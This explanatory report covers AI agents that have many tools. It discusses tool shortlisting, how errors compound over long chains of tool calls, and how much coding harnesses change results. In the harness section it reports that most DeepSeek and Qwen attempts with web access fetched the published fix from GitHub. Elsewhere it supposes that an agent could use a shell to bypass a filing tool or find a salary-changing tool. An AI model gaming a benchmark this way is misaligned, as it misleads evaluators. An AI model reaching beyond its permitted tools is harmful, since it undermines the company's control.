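Matching by meaning uses a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. It added around 10 points for all three models. On 1,435 requests from real users, labelled by three linguists, it added 10 to 17 points. It takes about 50 milliseconds and cuts the prompt from 584 descriptions to 20.

Filtering tools by word matching did worse than not filtering them, because office tools have so many words in common. When the model picked an assistant first, it usually picked only one, and if it picked wrongly, the right tool was no longer available. In Xu and colleagues' test, picking the service first worked far better than ranking all the tools at once, but that ranking used word matching, which did badly in both studies.

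Filtering still leaves errors. With Gillespie and Perry's best method, about 9% of requests failed because the shortlist contained no suitable tool. Another 10% failed because the model chose only unsuitable tools, compared with 31% when it was given the full catalogue.

The length of the shortlist matters too. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to set it separately for each request, using a reward that takes account of luck. If the shortlist has $K$ of $N$ tools and only one tool is right, a random shortlist contains it with probability $K/N$. When the program's shortlist contained the right tool, its reward was

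$$\log_2 \frac{N}{K}$$

With 370 tools, a shortlist of five earns 6.2 and a shortlist of 50 earns 2.9, so the program learns to stop early when the top matches look good. On 120 test requests, they compared its shortlists with fixed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the choice:

| Shortlist | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Right tool chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
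| Adjusted, average 2.2 tools | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Shorter lists made the choice easier, but the fixed list of five still gave slightly more correct choices overall, about two more per 120 requests. In this test the model had to choose one of the tools shown, so it couldn't search again when none of them fitted. An agent that could search again might do better with short lists.

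In a small pilot, Xu and colleagues compared filtering with a change of model. They ran two cheap models on 192 test cases, some with long tool lists and some with other difficulties. Running the same model again succeeded in 67.7% of cases, filtering the tools by their descriptions in 78.6%, and switching to GPT-5.6 Luna in 99.0%. Luna lost 16.7 points with a long, fixed list, so switching to a stronger model can help more than filtering tools for a weaker one, even when the stronger model also does worse with long lists.

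### A few tools that combine

Giving an agent a few tools that it can combine also widens what it can do. A shell needs only one description, but it can run hundreds of commands and combine them. The common commands are already in models' training data, so the prompt doesn't have to list them. A single line can also process a whole folder of receipts, while a purpose-made tool would need a separate call for each receipt.

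The best evidence that this works comes from programming, where the top entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard all let the model write its own shell commands. But specialized file-editing tools have helped some models too, and shell commands suit programming unusually well.

None of these experiments compares the same model doing the same work with a shell and with hundreds of specific tools. Lou and colleagues come closest. They conclude that simple tools can be very effective if they combine well and together cover what users often want. They recommend using tools for predictable operations, such as running a search, and leaving the planning to the agent. But their sets of 8 and 88 tools had different authors and ran in different harnesses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of tools.

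Giving an agent a shell also means losing some control over it. If the expense agent could reach the accounts through a shell, it could bypass the filing tool, so the accounting system itself would have to enforce the rule about matching totals.

### The expense-claims agent with more tools

Suppose the company connects the narrow agent to its travel, payroll and accounting systems, increasing its tools from three to 300. At 200 tokens each, the descriptions would take up 60,000 tokens per prompt. The taxi claim needs four rounds, so the agent would process about 240,000 tokens of tool descriptions to claim a €42 fare, compared with 2,400 before.

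The agent might also choose the wrong tool. A request to "claim back this fare" could match the filing tool, a refund request to the taxi company, a mileage form or a payroll adjustment. A strong model would probably choose correctly if each description stated what the tool is for and when not to use it. A cheap model might not. The company should also check that the model's response limit leaves enough room for its reasoning.

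The currency converter is a much better addition. It makes a new kind of claim possible, uses about 200 tokens a round and resembles none of the other tools. The company could keep it in every prompt along with the original three, and let the agent search for the rest when a request needs them. It should test this setup with requests in employees' own words, because models do much better when the request includes the tool's name. It should also record whether the right tool was on the shortlist each time. If the tool was missing, the search needs fixing. If it was there but the model chose another, the problem is in the tool descriptions or the model.

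The shortlist doesn't limit what the agent is allowed to do. If one of the 300 tools can change salaries, the agent may find it through the same search that finds the mileage form, so the company has to block it with a permission rule or leave it out of the catalogue.

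## How do errors build up over a long chain of tool calls?

An agent with more tools can attempt longer jobs, and a longer job gives it more chances to make a mistake. To claim for a hotel bill in dollars, the expense-claims agent has to read the bill, convert the total, look up the policy and file the claim. If it misreads the bill, the claim will be wrong even if it does every later step correctly.

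### The simplest model

Suppose a job has $N$ steps, the agent has to get every one of them right, and it gets each one right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before. Then

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = p^N$$

Small differences in $p$ matter a great deal over a long chain:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting 100 steps right | Steps until the chance falls below one half |
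|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

The narrow expense agent makes only three tool calls for a taxi claim, so if each call succeeds 99% of the time, it would get 97% of claims right. Codex can make hundreds of calls in one turn. At the same rate, a chain of 300 calls would succeed about 5% of the time.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this formula only as a baseline. The formula assumes that agents never repair an error, and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. Either assumption can be badly wrong, so the true success rate can be well above or below $p^N$.

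### Errors that an agent can repair

A more general formula counts failures instead of errors. A failure is final, such as a wrong payment that nobody can recover. The hazard $\lambda_t$ is the chance that the run fails at step $t$, given that it hasn't failed before. The chance of getting through $N$ steps without failing is then

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

If the hazard $\lambda$ is the same at every step, the probability of completing $N$ steps without failure is $p^N$, where $p = 1 - \lambda$. But the hazard can rise after an error or fall when the agent notices and fixes one.

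To show how much repair matters, Wang and colleagues use a model with three states. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent could still fix) or failed. At each step it moves between these states with the following probabilities:

| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $1-q$ | $q$ | 0 |
| Contaminated | $r$ | $1-r-b$ | $b$ |
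| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the expense agent reads €42 as €24, so the run is contaminated. At each step, the run returns to the clean state with probability $r$, for example because the agent rereads the receipt. It fails with probability $b$, for example because the agent does something irreversible with the wrong total.

Wang and colleagues set $q$ to 3% and $b$ to 5%. With no repair, about 5% of runs are in the clean state after 100 steps. If the agent repairs a contaminated run with a probability of 25% per step, nearly 60% are. These numbers are only an illustration, but the reason for the difference is general. A contaminated run ends in either repair or failure, and the share that ends in failure is $b/(r+b)$. Without repair, that is every run. With a repair rate of 25%, it is one in six, so the long-run hazard falls from about 3% per step to about

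$$q \cdot \frac{b}{r+b} = 0.03 \times \frac{0.05}{0.30} = 0.5\%$$

To get the same result without any repair, the agent would have to make one sixth as many errors.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-hazard idea to METR's time-horizon data. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

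$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

The formula gives the horizon at any success rate. For 80%, we solve $2^{-t/h} = 0.8$:

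$$t_{80} = h \cdot \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,h$$

Ord quotes METR's estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which Ord considers close enough given how noisy the data are.

This is a weak test of the model because both of METR's figures come from one fitted curve, so the comparison is between two curve shapes. The shapes are hard to tell apart on short tasks but very different on long ones. The table uses a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for both curves and sets the slope of METR's curve ($\beta$) to 1, which reproduces the 15-minute figure.

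| Human time | Half-life model | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

Ord judged that the two curves fitted METR's data about equally well overall, and preferred the half-life curve because it is simpler. He hadn't run a formal statistical comparison.

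If Ord's model is right, high reliability is very hard to reach. An agent's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, would be 1/69 of its 50% horizon, because a chain of 69 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds about half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 99% horizon would be 51 seconds of human work. Ord also took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that these agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

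The constant-hazard model didn't fit people so well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put their success rate on 12-hour tasks at about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the graph may combine people of different ability.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change over time:

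$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. This is the half-life model if $\kappa$ is 1, but if $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model and for people, and concluded that agents get better over time instead of accumulating errors. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents probably don't have a constant half-life after all.

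But the same pattern could appear even if the hazard never changed during any task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The agent would succeed on about 45% of one-hour tasks. If a single constant hazard applied to all tasks, it would succeed on about 20% of two-hour tasks, but in this mix it would succeed on about 36%. The risk appears to fall with length because nearly all the successes are on the easy tasks.

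*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If METR's curve has a slope $\beta$ of 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a slope of about 1, so we can't tell from them whether its hazard falls, rises or stays the same during a task.

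If the hazard is constant, two separate runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one run is to succeed on a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If both runs succeed more often than that, Zhao's model implies that the hazard rises during the task. Zhao compared runs from different batches for five frontier models on METR's original tasks and found this sign of a rising hazard in every case. On METR's enlarged task set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

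This is some evidence against Hamilton's conclusion, but it depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify. Zhao points out that the same result could appear if human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI, and there is good reason to think it is. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that repeated runs of a task were unanimous in 83% of cases, against about 60% if they were independent. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. The hazard per human minute therefore isn't the hazard per step, and the risk per minute varies along METR's scale.

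### Twenty linked subtasks

Zhao concludes that researchers need experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. The researchers work at Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The benchmark has 13 "worlds", each a simulated set of online services. A typical subtask begins with a failed request, such as one caused by an expired login, and the agent has to fix the problem and return a particular value. The subtasks in a world form chains of up to 20, and 19 models attempted every task five times in the same simple harness.

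GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If errors were independent, it should have completed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains. It completed 72.7%.

| Subtasks in the chain | Predicted from $0.949^N$ | GPT-5.5's actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 59% | 75.0% |
| 15 | 46% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 35% | 72.7% |

The longest chains come from only 11 worlds, so the 90% confidence interval for the last figure is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, though it still excludes 35%. The other models showed the same pattern. Across all 19 models, on nine worlds, the independence assumption predicted 41.4% at 20 subtasks, while the models achieved 74.4%.

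Part of the gap may come from how Wan and colleagues grade the chains. They check only the answer and the state of the system at the last subtask, plus the earlier results that a later subtask depends on. They also deliberately kept the links between subtasks sparse, so an agent can skip work that the final result doesn't need. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains typically took only 14 tool calls. If the agent had to get only six of the 20 subtasks right and errors were independent, the expected success rate would be 73%, almost exactly what GPT-5.5 achieved. Wan and colleagues don't report how many subtasks counted in each chain, so we can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

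Results were much worse where grading was stricter. On two of the 11 worlds, no model ever completed a 20-subtask chain. The grader there checks intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention. A reference solution passes, so the chains are solvable, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed because of the instructions or because the work was too hard. Without these two worlds, GPT-5.5's success rate rises to 88.9%.

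Wan and colleagues' other explanation is that an agent that succeeds on one subtask is more likely to succeed on the next. An agent that could do everything in 95 of 100 worlds and nothing in the other five would have a 95% success rate both on single subtasks and on chains of 20. Real agents are less extreme, but a model that understands how one world's services work will probably handle most of the requests there.

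The failures weren't spread evenly along the chains either. On the nine remaining worlds, 77% of failed runs did all the required work correctly and then gave a flawed final answer, for instance one with a wrong value or a missing field. Almost all of these runs came from two worlds. A longer chain seems to add risk mainly because the agent is more likely to meet something it can't do, and much less because every step adds a small, equal risk.

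### When one error spoils the rest

Other experiments show much more damage from early errors. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built chains in which each call depends on the previous one. Each tool turns one number into another using a hidden formula, and whether the result is odd or even determines which tool the model should call next. They tested each model both with a correct history of earlier steps and with its own results, including any mistakes. The table shows the share of correct calls for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

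| Calls in the chain | With a correct history | With its own history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% |

In chains of six calls, one small model lost 69% of its accuracy to its own earlier mistakes, and another, ALLaM-2-7B, lost 68%. Larger models did far better. Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 steps, and Llama 3.3 70B lost about 19% in chains of six, though it attempted only 12 such chains.

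The scoring couldn't show recovery, because the formulas were hidden and a model that got one number wrong could never get back to the expected number. None of the 869 calls made after an error counted as correct. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same runs, giving credit when a call was the right continuation from the number the model actually had. By this measure, an earlier error reduced the two small models' accuracy by only about 15% and 32%, with wide uncertainty. Most of the loss therefore came from bad inputs rather than from the models becoming worse at following the rule, though the final answer was still wrong. Something like $p^N$ should apply here, because every step needs the one before and the agent can't go back.

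Length also did some harm without any earlier errors. With a correct history, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 54.3% (left-hand column). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, cites a larger effect in web agents. The agents' success rates could fall from 40–50% on a short version of a task to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history, mostly because they lost track of the goal and repeated themselves.

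Errors can also come from the tools. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolBench-X, a benchmark in which tools time out, rename their outputs, lose inputs or contradict each other. Every task remains solvable, for example by trying again or checking another source. The best of the 12 models scored 51.3%. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored 35 to 50 points higher when the tools worked.

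The 12 models averaged 42% on tasks whose calls could run in parallel and 37% on tasks whose calls had to run in sequence. Most models also did worse on tasks with five or more tools than on those with three or fewer. GLM-5.1 fell from 49.0% to 33.5%, but GPT-5.4 only from 44.2% to 42.2%. Tian and colleagues interpret the decline as compounding risk. That seems reasonable for some models, although tasks with more tools may also be harder in other ways.

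The models' main problem was not knowing what had gone wrong. After the first failed call, they most often tried the same tool again, whether or not that suited the fault. When Tian and colleagues told a model what the fault was after a failed attempt, it recovered 60–80% of the loss. Ten extra rounds without this information raised scores by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. In terms of the three-state model, a correct diagnosis raised the repair rate $r$ far more than extra rounds did. The test is generous in one respect, because the harness had information about the failure and its cause that a deployed agent would have to find for itself.

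Wang and colleagues summarise other studies in which errors seem to lead to more errors. In one, researchers inserted wrong results into an agent's history and its later accuracy fell, which is good evidence that the errors caused the decline. In another, GPT-4 in SWE-agent eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That difference is harder to interpret because failed edits are probably more common on difficult problems, where the next edit is also more likely to fail.

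### Older and newer models

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the steps of worked solutions to mathematics problems into tools, then plotted models' accuracy against the number of tool calls they made. Accuracy fell substantially with longer chains for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, most steeply for Llama. It was much more stable for Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 over the chain lengths they used.

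This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the newer models could often do the mathematics without tools. When Choi and colleagues gave the models only the intended tools, GPT-5 called a tool on 3.9% of the problems and Gemini on 5.4%, while GPT-4o-mini did so on 86.4%. GPT-5's curve is therefore almost no evidence of how it would do in a long chain of calls that it couldn't avoid. Claude is a better test, since it used tools on 65.6% of the problems and got 97.9% of those right.

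Tool use doesn't entirely explain the decline in the older models either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without tools fell from 88% on problems with two linked steps to 45% on problems with six, so the longer problems were harder anyway. With the intended tools, the decline was smaller, from 88% to 60%. Call counts are also hard to interpret, because an agent that makes mistakes often makes more calls. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long chain may be a result of errors as well as a cause.

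Even so, the newer models' results agree with Noorain and colleagues' finding that larger models made few errors in chains where smaller ones did badly. A model that rarely makes errors rarely needs to recover from them. These chains were short, however, with no more than eight calls in Noorain and colleagues' test. A model that makes no errors in 298 steps could still have an error rate of nearly 1% per step, which would matter in a chain of hundreds of steps.

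### When chain length limits autonomy

Chain length limits an agent's autonomy most when each step depends on the one before, errors are hard to notice and actions are hard to undo. In those conditions, $p^N$ is a reasonable guide to how often the whole job will be right. If a company wants 90% of jobs to be right without supervision, an agent that gets 99% of steps right could take 10 steps before a person needs to check its work. At 99.9%, it could take 105.

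The total length of the work matters much less if it consists of separate jobs. An expense agent that handles 20 taxi claims in a row, each with a 95% chance of being right, has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. But it will get 19 right on average, and a mistake in one claim doesn't affect the next. The company can let the agent run all day and correct the occasional error, as long as the agent doesn't carry over results from one claim to another.

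Recovery removes much of the limit when the agent can notice an error, work out what happened and go back before doing lasting harm. Coding often allows this, because a failed test clearly signals a problem and the agent can undo its edits. In the three-state model, any check must lead to a repair before the error leads to a failure.

Retrying isn't always safe. In APIFlow-Bench, the 19 models completed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 42% to 86% on all five. Someone who can pick the best of five attempts would hardly notice the difference between these models, but a company whose agent makes payments would, because a failed attempt may already have changed something. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which an agent's tool carried out an action but the confirmation got lost. Retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials, which for the expense agent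 would mean paying the same taxi fare twice.

The order of the steps therefore matters as well as their number. The expense agent reads the receipt and the policy before it files anything, so a misread total does no harm if the agent corrects it before filing. A travel agent that buys a non-refundable ticket at step three and discovers at step 30 that the date was wrong can't repair the mistake, however good it is at noticing errors.

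## With the model held fixed, how much does the harness change?

The harness controls how much of its earlier work an agent can still see, what happens after a failed tool call and when a run stops. A better harness should therefore help the same model finish more tasks, and developers expect it to. Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that popular coding harnesses go through more than two releases a day, and that one vendor advertises a gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code with the same model.

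Recent experiments found that switching between mature coding harnesses usually changes success by only a few points, though the cost can differ several-fold. Other comparisons found gaps in success of more than 30 points. Some of those gaps have a clear cause, such as a harness that handles long histories badly, but others remain unexplained.

### Crossed designs and reruns

Suppose the company with the expense-claims agent tries two models in two harnesses on the same 100 claims, and counts how many claims each combination gets right:

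| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 90 | 84 |
| Weaker model | 70 | 78 |

Every model runs in every harness, which is called a crossed design. The stronger model gets six fewer claims right in harness B than in harness A, and the weaker one gets eight more, so the average barely changes, from 80 to 81. The effect of the harness depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. If the company had tested only one model, its conclusion about the harnesses would have been wrong for the other.

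These differences could also be due to chance, because a model's output varies randomly from run to run. Rerunning the same model on the same tasks in the same harness shows how much scores vary by chance. Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores from ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A harness that beats another by three points in a single run may therefore be no better.

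Most published comparisons ran each combination of model and harness once or twice. In one that Liu and Han discuss, *Agents' Last Exam*, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. The model probably mattered more there, but without reruns we can't tell how much of the 4.9 points came from the harness rather than from chance.

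### Seven models in three coding harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran every model in at least one harness. Claude Code and OpenCode give the model tools for working with files, send long instructions with every request and shorten the history when it gets too long. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell and doesn't manage the history, so a run stops when the conversation outgrows the context window.

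The study divided SWE-bench Verified into a hard set of 45 tasks, which annotators rated as at least an hour's work, and a large set of 447 others, leaving out eight tasks that need a public web service. The agents had no web access, because in early runs that allowed it, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub.

The table gives the number of hard tasks that each combination solved. Where there are several numbers, they are reruns.

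| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

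Each harness outscored the others on two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses were within 1.5 points of one another, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

With only 45 tasks, such a test can miss a real difference. Two runs on the hard set typically disagreed on about six tasks. If the harnesses were equally good, each of those six tasks would be equally likely to favor either one. A split of 5–1 or 6–0, which is a gap of at least four tasks or about nine points, would then occur by chance about 22% of the time. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

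The large set is big enough to detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. Four of the models ran on it, which gives 12 pairwise comparisons between harnesses. In eight of these, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −5 and 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to 1.2), although Claude Code sends far more text with each request.

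Liu and Han also show that a single run can mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points below OpenCode. That gap was significant by the usual test, and someone who had done only this run would probably have reported a harness effect. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

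### Swaps, reruns and individual tasks

Two harnesses can get the same score and still solve different tasks, so Liu and Han measured the share of tasks whose result changed between two runs. On the hard set, the median share was 13% when they reran the same harness, also 13% when they swapped the harness, and 26% when they swapped the model.

The agents mostly edited the same files as well. Liu and Han measured the overlap between the files changed in two attempts at a task, where 1 means identical sets. The average was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for harness swaps and 0.74 for model swaps.

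If one harness were reliably better at certain tasks, it should win those tasks again in a second run. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models on the hard set. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five of these cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. This is about what chance would produce, though 12 cases are too few to rule out a modest advantage on particular tasks.

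Even large changes to a harness made little difference to a strong model's results. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks. Its score stayed within one task of that when Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools, removed the shell, or used a Claude Code release from a year earlier.

### The exceptions

The best-measured exception is Qwen3.8-27B on the large set, where OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit of 32,000 tokens per response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached its limit, but OpenCode didn't. The limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of those failed. Those failures were about 7% of the tasks, nearly the whole gap, though the model might have failed some of them anyway. Liu and Han then raised the limit on the 73 tasks where it had ended any OpenCode run, and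 successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits the explanation but could be chance ($p = 0.076$).

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode instead beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, with an interval of 7 to 23. On the large set, the two harnesses were less than two points apart with the same model. The 14-point lead was the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard set, so luck probably inflated it.

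Liu and Han found that the harnesses did about equally well on other kinds of work, though they tested this with only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than two points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code scored highest in the first run and lowest in the second.

### Cost

The table shows the average cost per attempt in the first run of each combination, except for the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash row, which combines two runs. Costs are in Chinese yuan, except those for Opus 5.5, which are in dollars.

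| Model and task set | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, large | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |

In the rerun of GLM-5.3-Flash, the ratio was 4.0. Over the two runs with this model, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 tasks and OpenCode solved 36, which isn't a detectable difference. But each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

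Liu and Han trace token use to three things: the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every request, the amount of history the harness keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grew with each step.

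### Shares of the variance

Another way to compare the model with the harness is to ask how much of the variation in results each explains. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, using a repaired benchmark of long software tasks. They ran three open models in three harnesses, once on each of 642 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
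|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Each run scores 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it didn't, and the variance measures how much these scores differ from their average. The task explained 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% includes chance and any cases where a particular combination of model and harness suits a particular task, which we can't distinguish from chance with one attempt per task.

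The model's share seems surprisingly small, but the three models were nearly as good as one another on these tasks. Their averages over the three harnesses were 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, which are 2.3 points above, 3.1 points above and 5.4 points below the overall average of 93.9%. The variance of results that are either 0 or 1 is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. The model's share is therefore roughly

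$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\,(0.023^2 + 0.031^2 + 0.054^2)}{0.939 \times 0.061} \approx 2.6\%$$

which is close to the published figure. If Inkling had solved 35% of the tasks and the other two models 95%, the same calculation would give 43%. A share of variance therefore depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose, and it isn't a general measure of how much models matter. The harness's share is small for the same reason, since all three harnesses are mature coding tools.

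One model, Inkling, accounts for most of the difference between models and most of the difference between harnesses. It did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in Pi than in the other harnesses. Without Inkling, the other two models would differ by less than one point on average, and so would the three harnesses.

The harness again made more difference to token use, but only for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

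### Banking work and long tasks

Harnesses also made little difference in an unusually demanding test outside programming. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, used 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model or a pitch deck. People took five hours on average to complete a task. An AI grader marked the work against more than 100 criteria per task in most cases. The score is the percentage met, weighted by importance. Each combination ran three times:

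| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6, score | GPT-5.2, score | Claude Opus 4.6, seconds per task | GPT-5.2, seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 54.5 | 704 | 1,771 |
| OpenCode | 53.2 | 56.1 | 702 | 977 |
| Goose | 52.9 | 56.7 | 889 | 1,024 |

The three harnesses scored within 0.3 points of one another with Claude and within 2.2 points with GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 took 1.8 times as long in the slowest harness as in the fastest. In a separate experiment, Lau and colleagues added bankers' background knowledge and formatting advice to the prompts, and scores improved significantly. All three harnesses are general-purpose, so they probably lacked much the same knowledge.

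METR compared harnesses because critics suspected that commercial coding harnesses would do much better than the fairly simple ones it uses to measure time horizons. One of METR's harnesses is a simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model advises, several propose actions and several rate the proposals, and the harness then carries out the best one.

METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To allow for chance, it recalculated them on many random samples of its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens, in case it had run short, barely changed its time horizon.

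Some of the problems arose because a harness designed to work with a user was run without one. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR also warns that its connections to the two commercial harnesses were still rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in that harness.

### Much larger gaps

Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory got very different results from a much bigger crossed design. They ran four models in four harnesses on up to six benchmarks, four times each. Including some extra systems for reference, they made 52,168 runs. The table gives some of the average scores.

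| Work and model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Software repair, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| Planning with a long history, MiniMax M3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| Planning with a long history, Kimi K2.7 | 8.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| Multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 | 58.7 | 70.4 | 11.9 | 12.0 |

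On software repair, DeepSeek beat MiniMax in Codex but lost to it in OpenCode. On planning with a long history, MiniMax did worst of all in Pi but scored 87.0 in Codex, where OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 scored 76.0. With four repetitions, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to luck.

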